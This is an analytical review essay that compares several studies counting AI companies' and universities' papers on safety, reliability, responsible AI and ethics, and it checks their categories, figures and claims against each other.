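This analysis is weakest on interpretability, which was the second most common topic even though the incentives for it look modest. Most customers won't notice progress, the benefits for products are indirect, and better tools might bring stricter rules sooner. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the high count may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to ordinary business incentives. But they left companies' values out of the analysis, partly because it is unclear how values would affect the choice of topics. If one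 company's values can account for most of the second-largest category, incentives alone don't reliably predict what companies will study.

### The forecast and what happened next

Delaney and colleagues predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain neglected, though they thought Anthropic might continue working on model organisms, a topic its researchers had pioneered. They expected some growth in work on honesty and power-seeking. They thought work on control and unlearning could also grow if researchers outside the companies showed that these areas were promising. They saw no strong reason for the four largest categories to shrink.

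Two newer counts allow a partial check. The headings in the table below don't match the 2024 categories exactly, so the pairings are approximate. Both counts cover all organizations, not just the companies.

| Category | Forecast in 2024 | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | Selected outputs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Neglected | 5 | 17 on emergent misalignment |
| Multi-agent safety | Neglected | 45 | 24 |
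| Safety by design | Neglected | 27 on agent foundations | 23, including 10 on agent foundations |
| Control | Possible growth | 9 | 22 |
| Unlearning | Possible growth | No separate heading | 18 |
| Honesty | Some growth | 34 on scheming and deception | 20 on lie detection and hidden knowledge |

The conference figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and the 2025 figures from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The second source needs particular care because its researchers spent only about two hours on each entry and included only selected examples, so its numbers cannot be used as shares. A reader from AE Studio also found that the entry on the company's work gave made-up titles for three real publications and cited a critique that did not exist.

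Research on control changed most clearly. The companies had no papers on it in the 2024 data, but by 2025 Google DeepMind had a safety team for loss of control, whose work included control and tests of alignment, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A commenter on the original study had asked why control was not listed as a neglected topic, since it had no papers and the companies seemed to have little reason to pursue it. Leaving it off the list turned out to be right, but the incentives analysis does not explain why the topic grew, because it found no regulation that would encourage control research and little benefit for products.

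The "model organisms" label undercounts research on the topic. Only five of 2,328 conference papers carry it, which makes the forecast for model organisms look correct. But research on emergent misalignment, which trains a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior and studies how it then misbehaves in unrelated situations, is close to what Delaney and colleagues meant by a model organism, and the 2025 review lists 17 examples. The topic was therefore no longer neglected across the field. However, these totals include universities and nonprofits, while the forecast was about companies.

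Multi-agent safety was not especially rare either, with 45 conference papers compared with 55 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This work may also have come mostly from outside the companies, which would fit the forecast. Safety by design shows the least sign of a breakthrough. Most of its 23 entries concern theory or early proposals, and nothing in either count suggests that the companies have moved away from deep learning, the method behind today's models.

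The prediction about the larger categories has been more accurate. Interpretability is the biggest topic in the conference data, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. OpenAI's 2025 publications include a paper on resisting attacks by using more computation at answer time, and the results of an alignment evaluation with Anthropic. Both fit categories that were already common in 2024.

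Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to use AI more in safety research, citing the example of an OpenAI team that had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind team devoted to automating alignment research.

Anyone repeating the study today would need different categories. The conference data include 53 papers on monitoring, a topic that barely existed a few years earlier, and the 2025 review lists another 17 outputs on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Under the 2024 scheme, such a paper could be classified under honesty, control or safety evaluations. Honesty and control have so few papers that this choice would determine which of them appeared to be growing.

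## Safety defined as reliability before and after release

Delaney and colleagues left out research on products already in use, along with most research on bias, but Strauss and colleagues included both. They define safety and reliability research as technical and policy research that finds or reduces harms from AI or makes models more reliable, at any stage of a product's life. They also counted the companies' other papers on generative AI, so their data show safety research's share of the total as well as each category's share.

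### What the definition includes

Tests of a model before release may not reveal how a finished product will behave. A chatbot combines a model with other software that looks up documents, filters requests and passes tasks to other programs. Outside developers can also connect their own software to the model through an API, and their products may lack the filters in the company's own chatbot. Strauss and colleagues give the example of Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to analyze conversations while protecting users' privacy, which covered the company's consumer app but not business traffic through the API. A product could therefore cause harm even if its model had passed every test, and researchers might need data from actual use to notice.

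The definition has eight categories. "Post-deployment" means after release.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Measuring a model's abilities, flaws and risks, including performance benchmarks and audits |
| Alignment | Making models act as people intend, including making them helpful; also deception and power-seeking |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Effects of products on the market, such as addiction, persuasion, flattery and misuse for profit |
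| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups, and ethical decision-making |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from AI systems that act on their own or with each other |
| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models work and reach decisions |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and disclosure by companies |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on models, leaks of personal data and theft of model weights |

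Testing and alignment both include much more than preventing harm. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, so a paper that introduces a harder mathematics test could count as safety research. Alignment includes making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", and a company wants any product to be functional and helpful. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Strauss and colleagues more accurately call the same 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research instead of "safety and reliability" research.

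### Sorting the papers

The 9,439 generative AI papers in the corpus come from the four main frontier companies, Microsoft, and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

Strauss and colleagues ran a broad keyword search with 23 terms, including "benchmarking" and "evaluation". They then used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to remove irrelevant results, which left 1,178 papers. The proportions they report are only approximate. Keeping half of the papers and then rejecting two-thirds of those would have left about 1,570, so the search or the model must have removed a larger share than reported.

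The model could not recover relevant papers that the search had missed. The list of search terms does not include "jailbreak", "toxicity", "hallucination" or "deception", so a paper on one of these topics qualified only if its title or abstract also contained a listed term. Many would, because the list is broad, but the omissions probably affect some topics more than others.

A language model also assigned each paper to exactly one of the eight categories and gave a reason. The model was o3-mini according to the appendix, but GPT-4o mini according to the notes under the charts. Strauss and colleagues don't report checking its choices against human judgments, so its error rate is unknown, unlike that of ETO's classifier. The model classified 92 papers from their titles because it had no abstracts for them.

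Allowing only one category per paper is a particular problem for research that combines a method with a subject. A benchmark that measures racial bias in a chatbot's medical advice fits both "testing and evaluation" and "ethics and bias", and the definitions don't give either category priority.

### Safety shares at companies and universities

Using fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues put the safety share at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities. Dividing by the study's row labeled "All Generative AI" gives higher shares, because that row leaves out the safety papers. The row's 2,157 company papers and 6,104 university papers add up to 8,261, which reaches the total of 9,439 only with the 1,178 safety papers added. The row's fractional counts also leave them out.

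| Group and counting method | Safety papers | Other papers | Total | Safety share | Share if the label were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, full | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| Universities, full | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Companies, fractional | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Universities, fractional | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% | 13.9% |

The corrected fractional shares are close to the published ones, though 16.7% would normally round to 17%. A reader who trusted the label would think a fifth of the companies' generative AI papers concern safety, but the correct share is a sixth.

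The corpus may also contain fewer than 9,439 different papers. The company and university rows add up to exactly that number, so a paper written jointly by Google and Stanford was counted either in both rows or in only one. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little" joint authorship between the two groups, which would limit any double counting.

The companies' lead over the universities does not depend on Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety research. Even if all 62 of Anthropic's papers were about safety, the other four companies would have a safety share of 13.2%, still above the universities' 12.2%. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website, but the missing papers are unlikely to reverse the order. Reversing it would take about 560 missing Meta papers if none were on safety, or about 940 if 5% were.

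The breadth of the testing category raises a more serious doubt. Companies compete on benchmark results, so they have good reason to write papers about measuring ability. If such papers make up a larger share of the companies' output than of the universities', part of the companies' 4.5-point lead has little to do with preventing harm.

The journal version probably uses the same data, so it likely omits the same papers, but it may correct the label and other errors.

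### The shift toward alignment and testing

Strauss and colleagues report that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while attention to bias declined. Their evidence is a chart comparing the number of company papers in each category in 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, but the chart does not give the values.

The first period lasts 36 months and the second, which ends in March 2025, only 27. If companies had published two papers on bias every month throughout, the chart would show 72 in the first period and 54 in the second, a 25% fall with no change in the monthly rate. Papers on alignment and testing increased despite the shorter second period, so their growth is convincing and probably larger than the chart shows. The decline in bias papers is harder to judge, because the shorter period and late indexing of 2024 papers would both exaggerate it.

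Some of the research on bias may also have moved to other categories. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of a model's personality, to be fixed before release. Papers that treat bias this way could easily end up under alignment, and papers that measure bias with a benchmark could end up under testing. A human reader could check this by looking for bias papers in those two categories.

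Bias research is also a questionable measure of attention to released products, although the abstract calls bias a "deployment-stage" issue. The study's definition of the ethics and bias category refers to biases "in data, training, and alignment", all of which arise before release. The category covering post-deployment risks and model traits deals most directly with released products, and it was small in both periods. The data therefore better support the claim that companies have published little on their products' effects than the claim that they have turned away from the subject.

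The earlier studies by Delaney and colleagues and by Toner and Acharya do little to confirm the shift, although Strauss and colleagues write that it broadly confirms those studies' findings. Delaney and colleagues excluded most research on bias, so they could not have seen it decline. Toner and Acharya did not separate companies from other institutions.

### Research on high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues ran another keyword search on all 9,439 papers to find research on eight areas of real-world risk. After adjusting for authorship, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) matched. The shares in the table below use the same totals. The counts for the eight areas add up to slightly more than the number of matching papers, presumably because some papers matched more than one area. The last column shows how many papers in each area, across both groups, the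 study also classified as safety research.

| Risk area | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output | Also classified as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% | 18% |
| Disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% | 85% |
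| Behavioral | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% | 38% |
| Commercial | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% | 94% |

The universities' higher share comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. In the other five areas together, the companies published slightly more relative to their output (2.9% compared with 2.2%), mainly because they published at twice the universities' rate on accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. Easy access to doctors and patients through their medical schools may partly explain the universities' lead in medicine.

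The text about these numbers contains several errors. It says universities published 57 medical papers, but the table lists 53. It says the universities' lead "widens to 3 or 5 times" in misinformation and medicine, but according to the counts, the ratio is about six in both. The April 2025 version also says that universities especially neglect many of these areas, but its own figures show the opposite.

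The choice of keywords affects the counts even more. A paper counts as medical if it mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it only mentions patients or diagnosis. "Recruiting" puts a paper in the commercial area, so a paper could qualify by describing recruiting volunteers for an experiment. The behavioral list includes "addictive" and "persuasive" but has no term for companionship or emotional dependence. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the 22 behavioral papers covers addiction or relationships with chatbots. This is weak evidence about relationships, because the search was unlikely to find papers on them.

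The keywords select papers by subject, not by whether they study a model before or after its release. A paper that tests an unreleased model on questions for clinicians counts as high-risk research, and so does a paper on predicting share prices with a language model. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers also count as safety research, so most of them probably describe uses of AI, not its dangers. But a study of millions of real conversations counts only if its title or abstract contains one of the keywords.

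The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the published summary of the study, overstates the findings when it says that "96% of corporate 'safety' outputs" stop at concerns that arise before release. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not of their safety papers. Applying the percentages in the last column of the table to the company papers gives about 32 safety papers in high-risk areas, or 12% of the companies' 255 safety papers. This estimate is rough because the percentages combine companies and universities.

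Some of the remaining 88% also dealt with issues after release. Strauss and colleagues had two language models, o3 and Claude 3.7, examine the testing and evaluation papers, and estimated that 15–35% of them dealt substantively with such issues. Testing is one of the companies' two main categories, so the 96% figure cannot be right if that estimate is even roughly correct. The estimate is shaky, because both models left many papers unclassified and Claude assigned most of its unclassified papers to the stage before release only "when pushed".

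### Studies of real-world use that the count can miss

Still, strikingly few papers cover what happens after release. Strauss and colleagues found only four on moderating or filtering content, although AI companies filter their products' output every day. Going by their titles, two of the four are about advertisements on Google and a third is about bots that moderate open source software projects, so none of these three deals with a chatbot's answers.

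Some of the missing work exists in other forms. Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports on how criminals and political operatives misused their models. Anthropic's March 2025 report described recruitment fraud, malware development and networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues cite this report as proof that the harms are real and argue that the company has not responded with a matching amount of research. Their corpus includes such reports only if they classified them as research posts.

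System cards are the clearest omission from the corpus, because they often contain a company's most detailed account of a product's risks. Strauss and colleagues mention that the card for OpenAI's o1 model discusses persuasion, but criticize it for describing the risk without a corresponding safeguard. Including system cards would add more work on product risks to the corpus, though most of the tests in them take place before release.

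*Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organizations in general govern AI, suggests that this difference between kinds of publication is common. It compares academic literature with grey literature, meaning reports and guides published outside academia. Academic work tended to emphasize principles and governance before release, while grey literature more often emphasized practical controls and oversight afterward. If AI companies follow the same pattern, a corpus of mostly academic papers will understate their concern with released products.

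Companies have also begun to study ordinary use of their products. Anthropic described Clio in a paper in December 2024, and in April 2025, just after the corpus ends, it published an analysis of the values its model Claude expressed in real conversations. Strauss and colleagues cite the second paper as an example of growing interest in speculative questions about whether models have values or consciousness. But it used the kind of data from a released product that they want companies to study. The AI Disclosures Project is more positive about Clio, calling it "impressive" and a possible basis for Anthropic to lead in monitoring behavior after release.

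### Citations

Companies publish fewer papers than universities, but their papers have more citations on average, with 78 per company paper and 22 per university paper in the data of Strauss and colleagues. Google DeepMind alone has 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities.

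A few famous papers strongly affect these averages. The OpenAI paper missing from the data has 13,000 citations, as many as about 590 average university papers. Including it would raise the companies' average from 78 to 87 and OpenAI's from 278 to about 470. The data contain an earlier version with a different title, so a search by title could not find the citations. Strauss and colleagues noticed the problem because the paper is well known, but they might not notice the same error in an obscure paper. Another 43 papers have no citation count.

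They also tested whether the companies' advantage remains after accounting for a paper's topic. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a paper is among the 1% most cited. Missing citation counts were treated as zero. They report that company authorship raises the probability from below 1–2% to around 9%.

The 9% figure cannot apply to company papers in general. The top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94 papers, and even if the companies had written all of them, that would be only 3.7% of their 2,540 papers. The figure more likely applies to a single topic with few papers, where two or three highly cited ones would be enough to produce it. The companies' advantage in average citations is too large to be explained by these problems alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

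Citations measure attention better than they measure the value of research. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later apply and refine. A paper behind a popular product also attracts citations from people who study or use that product.

### Commercial incentives and existential risk as explanations

Strauss and colleagues also claim to explain this pattern in company research. In the abstract of the April 2025 version, they write that attention to issues after release has waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". They keep this wording in the abstract of the journal version.

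The commercial argument is that studying a released product can produce evidence against its maker. Findings about addiction or bias could reduce sales, invite regulation or help people sue. The AI Disclosures Project compares AI companies to Facebook, which withheld internal research on how its algorithms harmed users. Strauss and colleagues also cite recent cases in which companies loosened restrictions despite known problems. For example, Meta allowed more explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after families sued another company, Character.ai, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

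The argument about existential risk (the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is that researchers' beliefs shape what they study. Those who expect the greatest danger to come from a powerful model acting on its own will study the model and pay less attention to the product around it. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment and evaluation research to writers who held this view. They contrast OpenAI's recent work with its papers from 2019 to 2022, some of which examined how people might misuse language models and how the models could affect society.

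Both explanations are plausible, but counting papers can't show which is right because both motives would lead to nearly the same counts. Alignment and testing make products more useful and also address fears of a dangerous model, so either motive would increase research on them. Comparing companies could help, since Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI products but concern about existential risk should matter more at Anthropic. However, most companies in the study have so few safety papers that the charts omit the numbers for many of their categories.

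The universities' low share of high-risk papers is evidence against the commercial explanation. Universities have no chatbots to protect from lawsuits, yet only 6% of their papers matched the high-risk keywords, compared with 4% for the companies. If fear of bad publicity were the main reason for the companies' low share, the universities' share should be much higher. Strauss and colleagues reasonably answer that universities lack the necessary data. Companies keep records of what users ask and how products respond, while outside researchers depend on press reports and a few public collections of conversations. Universities may therefore lack the data and companies the motive, but paper counts cannot test either claim. Strauss and colleagues also believe that concern about existential risk has spread to universities such as Berkeley and Stanford, so universities are also a poor comparison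 for testing whether that concern explains the companies' low share.

The high rate of company papers on accuracy is mixed evidence for the commercial explanation. Hallucinations are embarrassing and have led to legal trouble, which gives companies a reason not to publicize them, but reducing them also makes a product more useful. The companies' behavior fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which they publish on faults they hope to fix and avoid profitable ones, such as a chatbot that people find hard to stop using. Six company papers on behavioral risks are too few to confirm this.

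In spring 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it agree with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no specific tests to track this after release. It was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of its release process. Commentators agreed that this was a failure but disagreed about its cause. The AI Disclosures Project considers it typical of an industry that neglects released products for commercial reasons. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and commentator, called it an honest technical mistake and argued that OpenAI's culture favors useful answers over keeping users hooked. The AI Disclosures Project replied that, even so, competition for market share explains why OpenAI released the update despite conflicting test results.

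Explanations based on published papers can miss unpublished research. By OpenAI's account, the company was studying emotional reliance at the time, so a lack of papers on such a topic would not have meant a lack of research.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to companies' records of high-risk products. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. This access would help find harms and allow a better test of the commercial explanation. If universities then published much more about released products while companies with the same data did not, a lack of data could not explain why the companies publish so little.

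## Safety defined as responsible AI and ethics

Strauss and colleagues treated ethics and bias as one of eight safety categories, while other researchers make it their whole subject. Responsible AI research examines the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, such as whether a system treats groups fairly, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how it affects people's privacy. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) contains the largest count of company papers on these questions.

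### How responsible AI differs from the other definitions

The three definitions overlap, but each covers papers that the other two leave out. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Invented paper | Large-scale misuse and accidents | Reliability before and after release | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a simple game-playing program can learn to avoid being switched off | Yes | No | No |
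| A benchmark of how often chatbots make mistakes in computer code | No | Yes | No |
| A study of a bank's loan-scoring system that turns down qualified women | No | No | Yes |

Strauss and colleagues would leave out the first and third papers only because neither concerns generative AI. A paper on racial stereotypes in a chatbot's answers would fit their definition and also count as responsible AI. Responsible AI overlaps with accident prevention too. Ahmed and colleagues consulted eight experts to draw up a list of responsible AI keywords, which includes "AI safety" and "value alignment".

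### Company and university papers from 2010 to 2022

Ahmed and colleagues collected 679,919 papers from Scopus by 1,771 companies that held at least one US patent in AI. For comparison, they collected 5,265,419 papers from 100 American universities that lead in computer science. Both sets include papers on every subject, so the researchers first had to find the AI papers and then the ones on responsible AI.

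The researchers' main method combined two trained classifiers. One scored the abstract and supplied 70% of a paper's total score, and the other scored the title and the name of the journal or conference. The training examples included 930 responsible AI papers, about four-fifths of them from three conferences on the subject (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). When the researchers checked 500 results by hand, 92.4% were correct. They repeated the analysis with a search for more than 170 keywords and again with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found similar patterns.

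Of the 519 companies with at least one AI paper, 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. On average, the 100 companies with the most AI papers published less on responsible AI, relative to their other AI research, than the 100 universities did. Weighting papers by citations hardly changed the gap. But IBM, Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI at rates comparable to those of leading universities.

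The average for the 100 companies is therefore weak evidence about AI developers, because the group includes ExxonMobil, Pfizer, Halliburton and the State Grid Corporation of China. Their AI papers probably deal mostly with drilling, drugs and power networks, where fairness questions come up less often.

The universities' numbers may also be too high. Ahmed and colleagues grouped the responsible AI papers into ten topics by their wording. The most typical words for the topic they named "equitable AI" include "poverty", "inequality", "income" and "households", and none of the words listed refers to AI or algorithms. The classifier seems to have flagged some ordinary economics and social science papers as responsible AI. Universities write far more of those papers than companies do, so this error would make the gap between them look wider. The check with Gemini should be less prone to this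 error, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size.

### How the 2026 revision changed the claims

The first version, from May 2024, was much harsher. In its abstract, Ahmed and colleagues described a "stark disparity" between the companies' dominance of AI research and their work on responsible AI, and said more such work was urgently needed. Ahmed (2024), summarizing that version under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote that about 90% of AI companies did not engage with the subject. Only 3.3% of the 1,771 patent holders showed "meaningful engagement", and about 11.2% of the 519 companies with AI papers were involved.

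Both versions cover the same years and the same number of companies, so the rise from 11.2% to 34.5% doesn't mean that companies published more. The two percentages are consistent when converted into numbers of companies.

| Test | Companies (approximate) | Share of 1,771 patent holders | Share of 519 with AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any responsible AI paper | 179 | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| "Meaningful" engagement | 58 | 3.3% | 11.2% |

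The stricter test was probably a minimum number of papers, since the revision mentions five or more as a sign of sustained commitment. The claim about 90% of companies is accurate but misleading, because nearly four-fifths of the companies without a responsible AI paper had no AI papers at all.

The revision also describes the same data more mildly and more fairly. It calls the companies' engagement "comparatively limited", stresses how much companies differ, and credits their researchers with influential work. It adds examples of responsible AI work that a count of papers can miss, such as IBM's free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias.

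### Company authors at conferences

The conference comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues checked the authors' employers on all 851 papers from FAccT, AIES and EAAMO between 2018 and 2022. Each year, roughly 20% to 23% had a company author. Their total of 160 company papers gives 19%, so either the range or the total is slightly off. At ten leading general AI conferences, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% over the same years.

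Companies were therefore a smaller presence in responsible AI, and the gap was growing. But the responsible AI conferences were growing, so the steady share does not mean that companies withdrew from the subject. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the three conferences had a company author, and ten had an author from Google.

A second comparison, of how many companies took part, is much weaker because it ignores conference size. More than 250 companies published at each of the ten general conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. But the general conferences averaged over 6,000 papers each in those years, while FAccT had 383, so FAccT attracted many companies for its size.

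### The topics that companies choose

To compare topics, Ahmed and colleagues analyzed 391 responsible AI papers written only by companies and 10,408 written only by universities. The companies concentrated on technical problems, such as explaining a model's decisions and making algorithms fairer. The universities wrote more about moral questions, accountability, human rights and the environment. Both groups worked on privacy. Commercial interest may explain part of the difference in topics, because a product is easier to sell if customers and regulators can understand its decisions. But any stray papers on poverty and inequality would also make the universities' research look broader than it is.

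The study is inconsistent about how the companies' range of topics changed. In the main text, it became more concentrated over time, but in the appendix, which covers papers from the three responsible AI conferences, it widened from four topics in 2018 to seven in 2022, while the universities' range went from eight to ten. The appendix is more trustworthy because it gives the numbers. But a group with few papers will cover fewer topics by chance, so these numbers exaggerate how narrow the companies' range was in the early years.

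An older study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022, first posted in 2020), found a similar pattern in preprints, which Ahmed and colleagues did not count. The study used a statistical model to identify the topics of AI papers on arXiv. It found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than university research. Companies specialized in deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing, and did relatively less research on other AI methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses such as health care.

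Klinger and colleagues worried that the field was settling on one design too early, as carmakers did with the combustion engine. They argued that a company gains most from methods it can sell soon and use in many markets, even if alternatives would serve society better in the long run. They wrote before chatbots made deep learning far more profitable, so this incentive has probably grown stronger. Their result concerns relative emphasis, so a company with thousands of papers can appear to neglect ethics and still publish a good deal on it.

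### Patent citations

Patents cite earlier research, so Ahmed and colleagues used these citations to test whether responsible AI research influences products. They matched the papers they were studying to a database of 32.7 million citations from US patents.

| Papers cited in US patents, 2010–2022 | Written with companies | Written with universities |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 88 | 396 |
| Other AI | 7,532 | 15,236 |
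| Responsible AI papers per 100 other AI papers | 1.2 | 2.6 |

They concluded that industry patents rarely build on responsible AI research, but responsible AI is also a small part of AI research, which could partly explain the striking raw counts. Their charts include a reference line at 2.5 responsible AI papers for every 100 other AI papers. If the universities' output was near that line, patents cited their responsible AI papers about as often as their other AI papers. The companies' ratio is lower, but so was their output on the subject. A convincing test would compare the percentage of papers cited in each group, adjusted for the papers' age, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations.

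The researchers also ran the analysis on just the patents for AI inventions and found citations to only three company papers and 17 university papers on responsible AI. The data on these patents ends in 2018, the first year covered by the study's data on responsible AI conferences, so most of the relevant research did not yet exist.

Patents are a poor measure of this kind of influence. A company may change or drop a hiring tool after a study finds that it disadvantages women, and neither step requires a patent.

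If responsible AI research seldom leads to inventions, companies may publish it for other reasons. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, which examines responsible AI and the European Union's data protection law. As its title suggests, the paper treats publishing partly as a way to get ahead of regulation.

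Reputation among job candidates may be another reason. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 companies and linked them to job advertisements, papers and patents. They argue that AI scientists care about responsible practices, so companies competing to hire them have to commit to such principles. But publishing principles costs far less than funding a research team, so competition for hires may not be enough to make a company pay for research.

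### Gaps in the data on frontier companies

The study by Ahmed and colleagues covers the four main frontier companies unevenly. The 100 companies with the most AI papers include Google, DeepMind (listed separately from Google) and Facebook, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out and a year after Anthropic was founded.

Counting only peer-reviewed papers excludes most of Anthropic's research and much of OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic published its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles, as a preprint, so it would not count. Its paper on the unpredictability of large models would count because it appeared at FAccT the same year. The study is therefore useful evidence about Google before the chatbot boom, but it provides almost no evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

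### OpenAI's vocabulary

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and reviewed 180 publications, of which they analyzed 30 that used "ethics" or a related word.

Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained such a word, and most of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word "ethics". In 2024 alone, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

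| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |

The ethics counts are slightly too low. The yearly numbers add up to 16, but by the researchers' description, the 16 articles contain at least 21 mentions. The counts also don't adjust for how much OpenAI wrote each year, so part of the growth in the other rows may only reflect more or longer articles. Neither problem is large enough to explain an almost hundredfold difference.

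Words related to ethics appeared in 17.2% of the publications, more than four times the rate for web articles. Wilfley and colleagues interpret this as OpenAI addressing researchers differently from the public. Document length may be a simpler explanation for much of the gap, since a word is more likely to appear at least once in a long paper than in a short web article.

Counting a word is also a weak way to measure a topic. An article can discuss stereotypes, privacy or emotional dependence without mentioning ethics, and a company can promise "ethical standards" in an article that contains no research. Wilfley and colleagues themselves warn of "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethical language to protect its reputation without changing what it does. By that reasoning, more frequent use of the word would not have been reassuring.

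The word "ethics" did not appear in OpenAI's web articles before 2019, and it appeared most often in 2024. Safety language became far more common on the website, but it did not replace earlier language about ethics, because there had hardly been any.

### Safety and ethics papers across the field

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, traced both subjects across the field by using language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four cover machine learning, three cover natural language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO.

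Their definition of safety is close to that of Delaney and colleagues. It covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and treats general reliability as a separate category. Ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
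| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics as a share of the two combined | 90% | 49% |

Safety grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% of papers to 4.0%, and overtook ethics in 2025. The number of ethics papers also grew, almost quadrupling while the conferences nearly tripled in size.

The classification of ethics looks sound. Silva and Oduro compared their first round of labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* classed as ethics, but for only 27% of those it classed as safety. Silva and Oduro labeled another 31% of the safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, mainly because *Mind the Gap!* defines safety more broadly, to include robustness. Researchers evidently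 agree much more on what counts as ethics than on what counts as safety.

Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to find out whose harms safety research considers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

Silva and Oduro's rules produce part of this contrast. A safety paper that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people, even if the catastrophe would kill millions. Papers on social bias in language models are classed as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the second point and add a check that does not use the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three used safety terms to describe the harm. This supports their claim that the two fields rarely overlap on this subject.

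### Displacement or separate growth

Silva and Oduro believe that safety has pushed ethics aside. They point to the frameworks in which AI companies set out which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Ahmed and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 that technology companies were cutting their responsible AI teams. Data from Strauss and colleagues appear to show companies publishing fewer papers on bias, which is consistent with those reports.

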